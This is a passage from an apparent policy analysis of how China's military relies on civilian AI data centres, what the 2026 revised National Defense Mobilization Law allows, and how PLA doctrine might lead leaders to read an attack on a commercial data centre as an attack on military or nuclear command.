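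The PLA has good reasons to prefer its own machines, and a few servers are enough to run a large open-weight model. Using a commercial data centre risks leaks, a busy centre might put other customers first, and a remote one can't be reached if the cable breaks.

Exovera's *The PLA's Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* reports that the PLA also bought about 5 billion yuan ($700 million) of fibre-optic cable in 2024. This is more than the $535.5 million in priced AI contracts that CSET found over two years. Fibre is harder to jam or tap than radio, and the PLA wants to use it in "mesh" networks. These connect ships, aircraft, satellites and ground units by many routes, so that messages can get through when some links fail. In June 2025 a military expert said on Chinese state television that a destroyer and an early-warning aircraft had already shared a live picture of the battlefield by data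 link.

Exovera thinks the fibre part of these networks is unfinished, but its source is an article on Zhihu, a Chinese website where almost anyone can post. It also describes several projects that would mix military and civilian systems. CETC, the state-owned electronics group, leads one for monitoring the sea that is openly meant for both. Another, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, is supposed to link 2,800 satellites to 100 computing centres on the ground. The first 12 satellites went up in May 2025, and most of the others don't exist yet. If the PLA came to rely on the finished constellation, some of its reconnaissance could depend on those ground centres.

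The PLA's networks are separate from the commercial internet in some places and entangled with civilian systems in others, and outsiders can't draw the boundary with any confidence. Even a closed military network might share a trench with a carrier's cable or a substation with a data centre. An attack on the trench or the substation could interrupt military messages even if the data centre was running no military programs.

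### Dependence in research, training and live operations

Military research probably depends significantly on shared computers. The Tianjin centre has defence clients, and the July 2024 request shows that at least one PLA unit wanted outside computing for a large project. Losing a supercomputing centre would hardly affect the PLA's immediate ability to fight, but it could delay a weapons programme by weeks or months, or longer if the researchers had not backed up their data.

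Training is more complicated, because the PLA relies on civilian data centres to produce better models even if it never rents a chip in them. *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, lists the development of PLA AI among the consequences of East Data, West Computing. This indirect reliance is probably the main reason to believe that claim.

The PLA could do some of this training itself. If each of the 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology has eight chips, as AI servers often do, the cluster has 3,792. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. The university would also need enough data and very good engineers, and its chips may be older than DeepSeek's. But it could probably train a useful model without a commercial data centre.

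According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips on the spot, but rented computing is "more than sufficient" for intelligence analysis. A commander directing air defences can't risk losing the connection to a data centre in Ningxia, but an analyst translating last week's intercepted messages can wait for it to return.

No public record shows a PLA command system running in a commercial data centre. Some could be secret, but given the purchases of local hardware, there are probably few. In a war, the state could also requisition commercial centres that have no military customers today.

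Intelligence work is harder to judge. It is technically suited to rented computing, and the PLA has already rented AI chips for other work. But intelligence units have more to hide than almost anyone, and the Tianjin leak is unlikely to have made them more willing to share a computer with 6,000 other customers. If a unit did rent its computing and had no servers of its own to fall back on, an outage could cut off fresh analysis within hours.

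## Laws and plans for mobilising civilian technology in war

In peacetime, a PLA unit that wants to rent computing needs a company willing to sell it, but in a war the government could order the company to help. China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets officials call on civilian property, staff and output once the country's leaders have declared mobilisation. In principle, a data centre that has never had a military customer could quickly be required to serve one, but Chinese officials have struggled for years to carry the law out.

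### The 2010 law and its revision

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws, approved the original defense mobilization law, with 72 articles, in February 2010, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2010). The committee received a draft revision in April 2026 and took it up again in late August, when NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) expected it to pass. The committee adopted the revision on 28 August. The revised law has 82 articles and took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

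The revision adds threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilisation, which in the 2010 text were threats to its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which suggests that Beijing could now use the law short of war. That may be right, but Article 47 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, already included development interests among the grounds for mobilisation. The loss of a large AI data centre could plausibly count as a threat to these interests, so an attack on one civilian centre could give Beijing a legal reason to mobilise the others.

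Normally the Standing Committee decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order. Article 14 of the final text, on the Party website Dangjian, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), also provides a faster route. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take mobilisation measures and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. After the purges, Xi and one general would make the commission's part of that decision.

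Beijing says foreigners are reading too much into these laws and plans. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, argues that having the legal capacity to mobilise is different from deciding to do it. It traces the revision to a reform the Party began in 2019, and compares the law to America's Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders first and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". This is a fair comparison, similar to Hua's defence of military-civil fusion.

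### What the technology articles require

Much of the commentary on the revision describes the April draft, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026). The final law has two more articles, so most article numbers have changed. The table pairs the draft articles on technology with their final versions. The last column is interpretation, since the draft doesn't mention AI models or data centres.

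| Draft article | Final article | What it requires | Possible effect on AI and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | More digital and "intelligentized" mobilisation | Officials could use AI to match civilian resources to military needs |
| 7 | 7 | A data service for mobilisation | Officials could find out who has which machines |
| None | 8 | Use of advanced technologies, and new mobilisation forces in "emerging fields" | AI companies could be asked to form or join such forces |
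| 44 | 46 | Security assessments of military supply chains | Officials could look for shortages of chips |
| 45 | 47 | Stocks of technology, data and software at organisations with military research, production or repair tasks | An arms maker could keep its own copies of models |
| 46 | 48 | Support for dual-use technology, and more common military and civilian standards | Programs could move more easily between civilian and military machines |
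| 47 | 49 | Priority for those organisations from their suppliers after mobilisation | An AI company could have to serve an arms maker before other customers |
| 70 | 72 | Official control of communication platforms and information | Companies could be unable to speak freely about an outage |
| 71 | Probably 73 | State control of telecoms, information networks, radio, energy and other industries | Officials could direct a data centre without taking it over |

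Article 4 is about the mobilisation system itself, not commercial AI. The final text, unlike the April draft, also commits the state to strengthening the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", the phrase that Cheung thinks replaced military-civil fusion. A March 2025 article in PLA Daily described an ambitious form of mobilisation in which large models would help turn civilian potential into usable capability and goods would go straight from factories to the battlefield.

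Legislators also expanded Article 7, which in the draft had only a short sentence setting up the data service. They added a power to collect and use data "closely related" to mobilisation, and a duty to keep it secure. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) concludes that no meaningful legal barrier now separates Chinese companies from the state's military data needs. Datenna sells checks on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Article 7 does limit collection to relevant data and lawful methods. But Chinese courts aren't independent of the Party, so a company would have little hope of enforcing those limits.

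The duties on data and software apply only to organisations with military research, production or repair tasks, and to their suppliers. If Norinco paid DeepSeek for technical help with its P60 vehicle, DeepSeek would probably count as a supplier and have to give Norinco priority after mobilisation. If Norinco just downloaded the model, it's hard to see how DeepSeek would count as a supplier.

Telecom and cybersecurity companies also owe "national defence service" under Article 60, according to Datenna. In the April draft, this service meant supporting combat operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order, and companies had to train specialist teams for it in peacetime. Teams that supported combat would come under military command. The list doesn't include AI developers or cloud companies, but the three state phone carriers, which also build data centres, would count as telecom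 companies.

### Whether a model is a mobilisable asset

In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman goes beyond the draft's text. She argues that it makes AI developers and other technology companies answerable to wartime planning, and that preparing for mobilisation is a permanent duty. She writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 therefore exists in a legal system "that treats it as a mobilizable asset".

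Article 10 requires organisations and citizens to complete their mobilisation preparations in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once mobilisation begins. It is less certain that officials could take an AI model. The draft defined the civilian resources they could take as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. A data centre clearly fits this definition, but a file of model weights fits only if officials stretch "other materials" to include it. They might well do so, because Chinese laws are often vague.

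Mobilisation powers hardly matter for Kimi K3, because it's an open-weight model that the PLA can download without invoking any law. They would matter more for models that a company hasn't released, for the engineers who understand them, and above all for chips, which a government can't copy as it can a model.

### From registration to compensation

Mobilisation begins with an annual survey in which officials record civilian resources that might be useful in a war. Article 26 requires the organisations surveyed to answer truthfully, completely and on time. The April draft allowed fines for companies that refused and then ignored an order to comply. Planners use the survey results and what military authorities say they would need to write mobilisation plans, which the military adds to its own plans for combat readiness.

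The military can influence some civilian projects even earlier. The State Council and the Central Military Commission approve a catalogue of construction projects and products that must meet defence requirements, and officials consult military authorities before approving a listed project. If the catalogue included large data centres, officers could ask for features such as protected power supplies or separate network connections years before a war.

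Once mobilisation begins, a PLA unit that needs a civilian facility applies to the local government. CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* explains that the government can take the facility if reserves can't meet the need in time. According to Thorne's (2024) testimony to a commission of the US Congress, *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, specialised offices then coordinate the request, and the government sends the owner an order. Under the draft, the owner would also get a receipt, and officials would arrange any changes the military wanted. When the military had finished with the facility, the government would restore and return it, with compensation for damage or direct economic loss.

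The final law also allows expropriation, in which the state keeps what it takes. Kwiatkowski notes in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the law promises "fair and reasonable" compensation, which the 2010 version didn't. But legislators dropped a sentence requiring the state to pay for converting civilian property to military specifications. The law doesn't exempt foreign companies.

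Instead of requisitioning a data centre, officials could use their control over information networks to make its owner run military jobs first, leaving banks and hospitals with whatever machines remained. This would be quicker than requisition and disrupt the economy less, but it would put military and civilian computing in the same building. If the PLA requisitioned the whole centre and moved civilian users out, the centre would in effect become a military facility.

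Two older laws apply in peacetime as well. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies to give security agencies and relevant military bodies the support they need. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Article 17 is less well known but more relevant here, because it lets intelligence officers requisition communication equipment, premises and buildings, and install their own equipment. The law covers military intelligence as well as civilian agencies. A military intelligence unit therefore has a legal basis for gaining access to a commercial data centre without a mobilisation order, although this doesn't show that any unit has used the power in this way.

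### Joining civilian systems to the combat system

Some Chinese military writers want the civilian and military sectors to be connected well before a war. On 26 March 2026, a PLA Daily article argued that civilian technology, resources and infrastructure "can be directly integrated into the combat system", in Hoffman's translation. The article describes embedding civilian systems in military structures, converting their functions, and getting the two to work together.

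The passage Hoffman quotes is a general argument about what can be done, with no named data centre, PLA unit or working connection. Its appearance in PLA Daily is decent evidence that the idea is respectable in the PLA. But if officers had already connected commercial computing to their command systems, readers probably wouldn't learn of it from this kind of article.

China's cyber militias are units of civilian volunteers who keep their normal jobs and serve under both the local government and the PLA. *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Green, 2025), a study for the security company Margin Research, examined 136 of them. Universities and state-owned enterprises used to supply most of the members, but since 2018 the government has tried to attract private cybersecurity companies with tax breaks and preference in procurement. Qihoo 360, best known for its antivirus software, has a unit, and Antiy Labs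 runs the largest that Green found.

The militias mainly defend networks, logistics systems and communications. PLA writers also expect them to help with offensive operations in a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Green says that companies such as Qihoo 360 and Antiy contribute tools and infrastructure as well as people. Disabling such a company's servers in a war could therefore deprive a militia unit of its equipment and also disrupt service for the company's ordinary customers.

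Green used news from PLA-affiliated outlets and articles by military scholars. These sources are more likely to describe a successful exercise than a unit that exists only on paper. Local officials can also create or disband units with little notice, so he calls his findings a snapshot. A militia at a cybersecurity company isn't evidence that the PLA has a similar arrangement with DeepSeek or with the owners of large AI data centres.

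### A poor record of execution

Thorne, an analyst at Recorded Future, lists problems with the mobilisation system, many of them drawn from Chinese military media and scholars. Officials were often unsure who was responsible for what, and mobilisation offices had too few staff. Civilian leaders neglected mobilisation because they cared more about economic growth, so the military did much of the work. Some local civilian offices answered to national offices under the Central Military Commission, which violated China's constitution.

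The surveys were unreliable too. Officials introduced new auditing and survey methods in 2018 and 2021, reportedly with moderate success, and in 2022 they began moving administrative work from the military to civilian economic planners. Thorne was writing two years before the law was revised, but in October 2026 Li Weihai, a national security scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told PLA Daily that one purpose of the revision was to fix unclear responsibility for drawing up plans.

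Militia training has also long been poor, according to Thorne, partly because military and business needs conflict. Employers need good security engineers year-round, and most of all during a crisis. Green is more positive and describes regular exercises with PLA units. Both could be right if a few companies, such as Antiy, have good units and many other places don't.

Drones are a useful comparison. China's civilian drone industry has about 70% of the world's production capacity, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the country's drone makers could meet only 60% of wartime needs, according to Domino Theory. Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, mostly blamed the difficulty of mobilising civilian companies. It argued that civilian assets are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities" without quick ways to find, organise and legally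 allocate them.

Computing should be easier to find than drones or trucks, because data centres don't move and the platforms built for the national computing network already monitor most of the country's AI capacity. Using the data centres could be harder. Besides the right chips and data, a PLA unit would need a secure connection and staff it trusted, and the centre's existing customers would need computing elsewhere. Hoffman cites a Chinese article that raises the question of whether the state can keep mobilising resources through a long war without causing wider economic and social problems. Taking computers away from banks would probably cause such problems.

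China's leaders may be more optimistic than this record justifies. Xi told officers at the joint operations command centre in 2016 that China had a complete mobilisation system and could "rapidly mobilize". Thorne thinks the leadership's confidence is moderate and growing. This confidence would make leaders more likely to mistake the loss of civilian assets for a military loss.

### One data centre at different times

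The consequences of an attack on a data centre could therefore depend on when it happened. Suppose the cyberattack on the cooling system in northern China comes a year before a war. The centre trains commercial models and appears in a mobilisation survey, but no officer uses it. The attack destroys computing capacity that the PLA might have wanted later but does not affect its current operations.

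If the attack comes a week after a mobilisation order, the local government may already have handed the centre over to the PLA. The centre would then be formally military, but the PLA's engineers may still be waiting for a secure cable, in which case the attack would again interrupt no military work. Three months later the centre could be processing satellite images for the PLA, and the same failure could delay intelligence reports within hours.

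The military could also start using the centre long before a mobilisation order. A PLA unit could rent machines there, and the April draft let the military requisition civilian resources for exercises and training under separate rules. The date of the order is therefore a poor guide to when military work begins.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a civilian data centre had begun military work. Thorne expects mobilisation of transport to leave visible signs, such as disrupted passenger flights and odd movements by civilian ships, perhaps months before a conflict. But a data centre that switches from training chatbots to analysing radar signals looks the same from a satellite. Its owner might say nothing, particularly if officials were enforcing Article 72 against "false defence mobilisation information".

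Cyberattacks make the timing even harder to judge, because intruders often break into a system long before they damage it. They could plant malicious code while a data centre is purely commercial and trigger it after the PLA has moved in. If Chinese investigators found the code before then, they would have to guess whether the intruders were targeting the company or the PLA, which might later take over the centre.

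## Chinese doctrine and statements on attacks against networks and command

If Chinese investigators found malicious code in a commercial data centre, PLA officers would interpret it using their existing ideas about how wars begin and what attackers want. Their textbooks describe a kind of war in which disabling the opponent's information networks is a main aim and civilian infrastructure is also attacked. Chinese laws and diplomatic statements are much more restrained. No public Chinese text seems to explain how Beijing would treat an attack on an AI data centre, so analysts have to infer the answer from writing on other subjects.

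### Which texts carry weight

Xi's statements and Chinese laws carry the most authority, followed by the government's white papers. White papers are partly meant for foreign readers, so they show what Beijing wants other governments to believe, which may differ from what it believes itself.

Military textbooks come next. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National Defense University publish in separate editions for senior officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* says the academy's 2013 edition may be more authoritative than the university's 2015 one because the academy has a more direct role in making strategy. Jamestown's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* adds that dozens of senior PLA authors worked on the 2013 edition and that it was heavily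 vetted. It should therefore be a better guide to the PLA's overall thinking than any one officer's article.

Even so, *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, warns that the textbook is "not a bible" of Chinese strategic thinking and that its influence on PLA leaders is "almost impossible to gauge".

Newspaper essays and scholars' articles have the least authority. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory posted online in March 2026, cites doubts about whether nuclear experts still influence decisions under Xi. Cheng adds that Beijing restricts discussion of nuclear weapons, so the leadership probably at least tolerates the views that are published.

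| Kind of text | Example | Who stands behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements and laws | Xi's 2014 remark that there is no national security without cybersecurity | Xi, the Party and the legislature | General principles and legal duties |
| White papers | The November 2025 paper on arms control | The cabinet's information office | Nuclear policy, in fixed wording |
| Military textbooks | The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* | PLA academies | How to fight, including on networks |
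| Military newspaper essays | A 2021 PLA Daily article on drone swarms and nuclear forces | The writer and the paper's editors | One threat or technology |
| Scholars' articles | Zhang Gaosheng's 2025 article on AI and nuclear command | The writer | Specific ways a crisis could get worse |

The texts with the most authority are the least specific. Xi has seen China's war plans, but his published remarks on cybersecurity are mostly slogans. A scholar who has never seen a war plan may describe exactly how a cyberattack could start a nuclear crisis.

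### War as a contest between systems

PLA writers often describe modern war as "systems confrontation". In this view, an armed force is a set of interdependent parts. Sensors find targets, networks carry the data, command posts decide what to do, and weapons carry out the decision. A force that loses its communications may still have most of its ships and missiles but be unable to use them together.

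PLA planners therefore want to paralyse the opponent's system more than to destroy everything in it. They try to work out how its parts are connected and which ones it depends on most. They would attack those parts early, with missiles, jamming or malicious code, and press on before the opponent could repair the damage. The idea draws heavily on the 1991 Gulf War, in which American air attacks on Iraq's command posts and air defences helped leave a very large army almost helpless.

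Tong Zhao and Li Bin give an example in their chapter of Acton, Arbatov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017), a Carnegie Endowment volume on how non-nuclear weapons could set off a nuclear war. Some Chinese experts have argued that, in a war over Taiwan, China should consider destroying American early-warning satellites. Without the satellites, American missile defences in the region would have less warning, and more Chinese missiles would get through. The satellites do no damage themselves, but they are worth attacking because they support the rest of the system.

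China's 2015 white paper on military strategy named cyberspace as a critical security domain, alongside the oceans, outer space and nuclear weapons. *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?* (Kania, 2016) found that PLA texts since the 1990s had consistently favoured striking first in information warfare. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* describes network attack and defence as routine, even in peacetime.

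PLA writers also draw little distinction between spying on a network and preparing to attack it. One text that Kania cites treats peacetime reconnaissance as generally preparation for a later attack, which an operator could begin by pressing a button. This makes technical sense, since an intruder who can copy files can often delete them too. If a foreign spy broke into a Chinese data centre just to steal the weights of an unreleased AI model, an officer who had learned network warfare from these texts might well conclude that the spy was preparing to shut it down.

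### Civilian networks in PLA writing

The 2013 textbook anticipates attacks on civilian targets, including power, transport and communications. The PLA probably expects both to carry out and to suffer such attacks, since the book covers attack and defence, though Kania's summary is unclear on this point. Major General Ye Zheng, an influential theorist at the Academy of Military Science, wrote in 2014 that the contest in cyberspace had no front line or home front.

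PLA writers also expect civilians to take part. A 2005 study guide from the academy observed that the lines between soldiers and ordinary people, and between civilian and military technology, had blurred. The 2013 textbook advised that, because military and civilian attacks are hard to tell apart, "in peacetime, civilians hide the military", and in wartime the two attack together.

Some of this is dated, because Kania was writing when the Strategic Support Force was new, and Beijing has since dissolved it. PLA writers also disagreed at the time. Ye and General Hao Yeli saw international rules for cyberspace mainly as a struggle between great powers, whereas Lieutenant Colonel Lu Jinghua, a more junior researcher, wanted China and the United States to start by regulating military operations there. Even Ye thought some kind of arms control might be possible.

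### Would officers see their own plans in an attack on China?

PLA officers who plan to paralyse other countries' networks might see the same plan in an attack on their own, since people often assume that their opponents think as they do. If these officers believe that civilians "hide the military" in Chinese networks, they might suspect that an attack on a civilian network was aimed at something military hidden in it. They would be especially likely to suspect this during a crisis over Taiwan, when they might be expecting a first strike.

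But the same doctrine could lead them to the opposite conclusion. An officer who thinks in terms of systems should ask what the damaged part did for the rest of the system. If a commercial data centre fails and every PLA network keeps working, the attacker either missed the military system or wasn't aiming at it. The officer also doesn't need a military explanation, because the textbook anticipates attacks on civilian infrastructure. An attacker might wreck a data centre to damage the economy, frighten the public or slow a rival's AI research.

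PLA doctrine is therefore fairly good evidence that officers would suspect a hostile state, and weaker evidence that they would think the state was attacking military command. To learn how Chinese experts interpret ambiguous American behaviour in practice, Zhao and Li reviewed published documents, interviewed experts, and held a private discussion with senior people from the military, the foreign policy community, the defence industry and universities.

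They found that Chinese experts tended to be optimistic about how others would interpret China's actions. Experts who discussed attacking early-warning satellites seemed to think Washington would recognise such an attack as a limited operation in a regional war. But American officials said they would see the loss of the satellites as a serious threat to their nuclear forces, since the same satellites would warn them of a nuclear attack.

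Chinese experts were much less generous about American weapons, and had always assumed that the United States wanted hypersonic missiles for a surprise attack on China's nuclear forces. They had therefore paid little attention to the chance that China might mistake a missile's target. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Chinese reports implied that the navy did so because it perceived a threat to China's nuclear missile submarines.

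The dispute over THAAD, an American missile-defence system in South Korea, shows how this reasoning can work. Washington and Seoul said the system was there to stop North Korean missiles. Chinese experts thought it was mostly useful against missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres. The Korean peninsula is only about 900 kilometres long, so they concluded that the real target must be China. American experts rejected the technical argument, but the Chinese experts were reasoning rationally when they inferred the system's purpose from what they thought it could do.

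Chinese leaders could reason about an attack on a data centre in the same way. If they believed that it would hurt the PLA, they might conclude that the harm was intended. The interviews are good evidence of a tendency to be suspicious, but they date from 2017 or earlier, concern weapons and sensors that could affect nuclear forces, and don't include Xi.

Chinese strategists may also be slow to consider accidents and misunderstandings. Zhao and Li describe a traditional belief that top commanders can control the course of a war, which left little room for the possibility that they might misunderstand it. China also has little experience of nuclear crises. The main exception is the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, when Moscow reportedly made an implicit threat to strike China's small nuclear force. The subject was more familiar by 2017, but some Chinese experts suspected that Americans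 raised the risks of escalation to discourage China from modernising its forces.

### What Chinese law and diplomacy protect

Chinese law draws a clearer line between civilian and military networks than the PLA textbooks do. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, gives extra protection to "critical information infrastructure", meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. It covers sectors including communications, energy, transport, finance and government services, and regulations from 2021 add the defence industry. A large AI data centre could easily qualify because of its customers, but officials don't publish a full list of designated facilities.

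The law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. A commercial data centre that counts as critical infrastructure is therefore still a civilian facility in law, and civilian regulators and the police are mainly responsible for overseeing its security. If foreigners attack critical infrastructure and cause serious damage, the law lets the government respond as it would to a crime, with the police freezing the attackers' assets or imposing other sanctions.

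Beijing has kept harsher options open, though. Its 2016 cybersecurity strategy lists military measures among the means China may use to defend its sovereignty in cyberspace. Xi has said that "cyber sovereignty is national sovereignty", a line that Kania describes as frequently quoted. Almost any serious attack on a Chinese data centre would violate that sovereignty, so Beijing could justify a response without claiming an attack on the PLA.

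In September 2015 Xi and President Obama pledged not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. Kania points out that the two governments define critical infrastructure differently and that the pledge does not rule out reconnaissance. The pledge also depends on agreeing when peacetime ends, which is harder because PLA textbooks describe the struggle on networks as continuous.

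Chinese officials don't appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 how they would respond to an attack on an AI data centre. The nearest statement is probably Mao Ning's March 2026 reply about American reconnaissance of Chinese infrastructure, in which she set no threshold for retaliation. Beijing may prefer to keep its options open, or officials may not have settled on a policy.

### No first use and its disputed limits

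China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it won't be the first to use nuclear weapons. The November 2025 white paper repeats that China won't use them first "at any time and under any circumstances". Read literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack or conventional strike, including one that destroys nuclear missiles or the systems that command them.

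Experts whom Zhao and Li interviewed accepted that reading for cyberattacks, saying that because of the pledge, China wouldn't answer one with nuclear weapons. Some also argued that governments are usually cautious about military retaliation for cyberattacks, and that such attacks rarely lead to escalation. They said a country worried about its nuclear command could build a backup that didn't rely on computer networks, instead of planning to fire its missiles early.

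According to Cheng, some other Chinese analysts argue that China should be free to use nuclear weapons first after an attack on critical infrastructure, or one that poses an "enormous threat". Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, attributes some of the opposition to the no-first-use pledge to fears about American missile defences and conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces. If such strikes destroyed most of China's nuclear missiles and missile defences stopped the rest, China would lose its deterrent while keeping its pledge.

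*Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 text from what is now the Rocket Force, is the hardest text to reconcile with the literal reading. It lists circumstances in which China might lower "the threshold of nuclear deterrence". These include conventional attacks on nuclear or energy infrastructure, political and economic centres, and big cities, as well as invasion and threats to the regime.

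The text recommends nuclear threats in these cases, not nuclear use. It also reaffirms China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and tells the missile force to follow the highest command. Cheng thinks Beijing might consider a threat compatible with the pledge as long as China didn't fire first. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, has suggested the passage could be a bluff to discourage conventional attacks.

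AI data centres aren't on the list. Planners could stretch "economic centres" to include them, but wrecking a cooling system is far less severe than bombing Shanghai. Shutting down several data centres by striking the power stations that serve them would be riskier, because energy infrastructure is on the list and the damage would spread far beyond AI.

American officers have often doubted the pledge. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, said he could drive a truck through it. Cheng checked five signs that China might be abandoning it and found two. China appears to have fitted about 24 warheads to missiles in peacetime, after long keeping the two apart, and it has put part of its force on higher alert. She found no exercises that rehearsed first use, no recent omission of the pledge from official papers, and no growth in calls to drop it.

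The two changes could also help China retaliate faster after a nuclear attack, so her conclusion that the policy still holds is reasonable. The omission test needs some care, because Beijing left the pledge out of a 2013 white paper without changing the policy. The omission caused alarm abroad, but Yao replied that the paper had a different format. Beijing included the pledge again in its 2019 and 2025 white papers.

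Cheng still thinks Chinese leaders might consider using nuclear weapons first if the regime's survival were at stake. Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai whom she cites, said more bluntly that any country would abandon its doctrine if that were the only way to survive. He's surely right, but the point hardly applies to a data centre. Losing one would matter that much only if leaders believed the loss had damaged their nuclear forces or was the start of an attack on them.

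### How an intrusion could look like a nuclear attack

Zhao and Li were more worried about this than most of the experts they interviewed. They considered what might happen if a country found intruders in its nuclear command system during a crisis. The intruders might only be gathering information and be unable to damage anything. But the defenders couldn't quickly find out how far the intruders had got, and might have to assume that they themselves were about to lose control of their weapons. The defenders might also see the intrusion as preparation for missile strikes, because it could reveal where the targets were.

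A country that knows its enemy has been developing cyber weapons may mistake an ordinary fault for a cyberattack. Fear of interference could also lead it to simplify the checks on launch orders so that an enemy couldn't block the orders, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

These arguments are about intrusions into nuclear command, so they apply to a civilian data centre only if it is connected to nuclear command or leaders think it is. Chinese experts don't agree on whether China has a dedicated nuclear command system, partly because they have no clear definition of "dedicated". Zhao and Li couldn't settle the question from public sources. If nuclear and conventional forces share communications, an attack meant for conventional forces could disrupt both, but that still wouldn't make a commercial data centre part of nuclear command.

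Researchers found hardly any discussion in Chinese of the dangers of mixing nuclear and conventional systems, partly because of secrecy. Experts who attended international meetings often didn't know how the nuclear forces operated, and their answers about how China would respond to an accidental strike on those forces seemed to be speculation. If experts had given so little thought to mixing two kinds of military system, they had probably given even less to mixing military and civilian computing.

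Zhao and Li found no hard evidence that China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose to deter attacks on the conventional ones, as Western analysts sometimes suspect. They thought the main reason was convenience, although some Chinese had begun to see the mixture as useful protection. The PLA's use of civilian computing could develop in the same way. A unit might rent chips because it was cheap, and officers might later decide that sharing a data centre with civilians was an advantage.

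### AI in nuclear command

Chinese experts have been debating whether to use AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to the missile forces. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), supporters think AI could sort through satellite and radar data, separate real warnings from false ones, and give leaders more time to decide. Some also want it to suggest possible responses. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which doesn't rule out any of these uses of AI.

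Critics worry that there are few real examples to train such a system on. An enemy could also feed it misleading data, or circulate a fake video of a leader. In 2021 analysts at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI could help attackers paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that the victim would feel pressure to use its weapons, with very little time to work out who was responsible. Other Chinese writers feared that terrorists or a third country could use AI to set nuclear powers against each other.

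Time matters more now because China is probably preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. Cheng reports that China is believed to have three early-warning satellites and also has large ground radars. One American specialist she cites thinks this approach would leave leaders only a couple of minutes to deliberate. If the computers that process the warnings failed during a crisis, leaders might have to decide whether they were seeing a technical fault or the start of a war.

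None of these sources places a commercial AI facility in China's nuclear command. Acton and colleagues wrote before today's language models existed. Cheng discusses satellites, radars and missile silos. China Brief describes what Chinese experts think AI could do but says Beijing has been opaque about its specific plans. A secret arrangement is possible, but the PLA's reasons for keeping ordinary command systems on its own machines apply even more strongly to nuclear ones.

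Analysts writing in China's Journal of Intelligence in 2021 recommended spare network capacity, better-protected facilities, and infrastructure that was less predictable and harder for an enemy to map. These are sensible protections against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but making Chinese infrastructure harder to map would also make it harder for a foreign government to know that a civilian target has no connection to nuclear forces.

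## The argument from shared facilities to a perceived military attack

Strategists worried about attacks on shared systems long before large language models existed. They mostly feared that, in a conventional war, one side would damage a satellite or radar that the other side also used for its nuclear forces, and that the victim would expect a nuclear attack to follow. A commercial data centre is a much less sensitive target, but leaders can misread an attack on one too, because they still have to guess what the attacker intends.

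### How attacks on shared command systems escalate

*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) focuses mainly on what Acton calls incidental attacks. In these, one side wants to hinder the other's conventional forces but also weakens its control of nuclear weapons, because both rely on the same equipment. China almost certainly has such equipment. Its air-defence radars, for example, help protect both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton describes three ways an incidental attack could make a war worse.

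In crisis instability, a country fears for its nuclear forces. If American strikes damaged shared Chinese radars, Beijing might think Washington was about to attack China's nuclear missiles. Beijing could threaten to use the missiles, or disperse its mobile launchers to protect them, which Washington might see as aggressive.

Misinterpreted warning means mistaking a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. Acton imagines a war in Europe in which Russia attacks the American early-warning system to help its conventional missiles get past missile defences. American officials might conclude that Russia was preparing a nuclear attack.

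The damage-limitation window is the period in which the United States could still reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, by finding the enemy's mobile missiles and intercepting any it launched. Both tasks depend on satellites and other sensors. If China began to disable them in a conventional war, Washington could fear that the window would close before the war turned nuclear, and might escalate while the window was still open.

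None of these applies directly to a data centre with no role in nuclear command. The damage-limitation window is the least relevant, because it comes from American nuclear strategy and Acton uses it to explain how Washington, not Beijing, might react. He considers crisis instability the most likely of them after American strikes on China. The loss of a data centre could cause it only if Chinese leaders believed that the centre supported their nuclear forces or that attacks on those forces were coming next.

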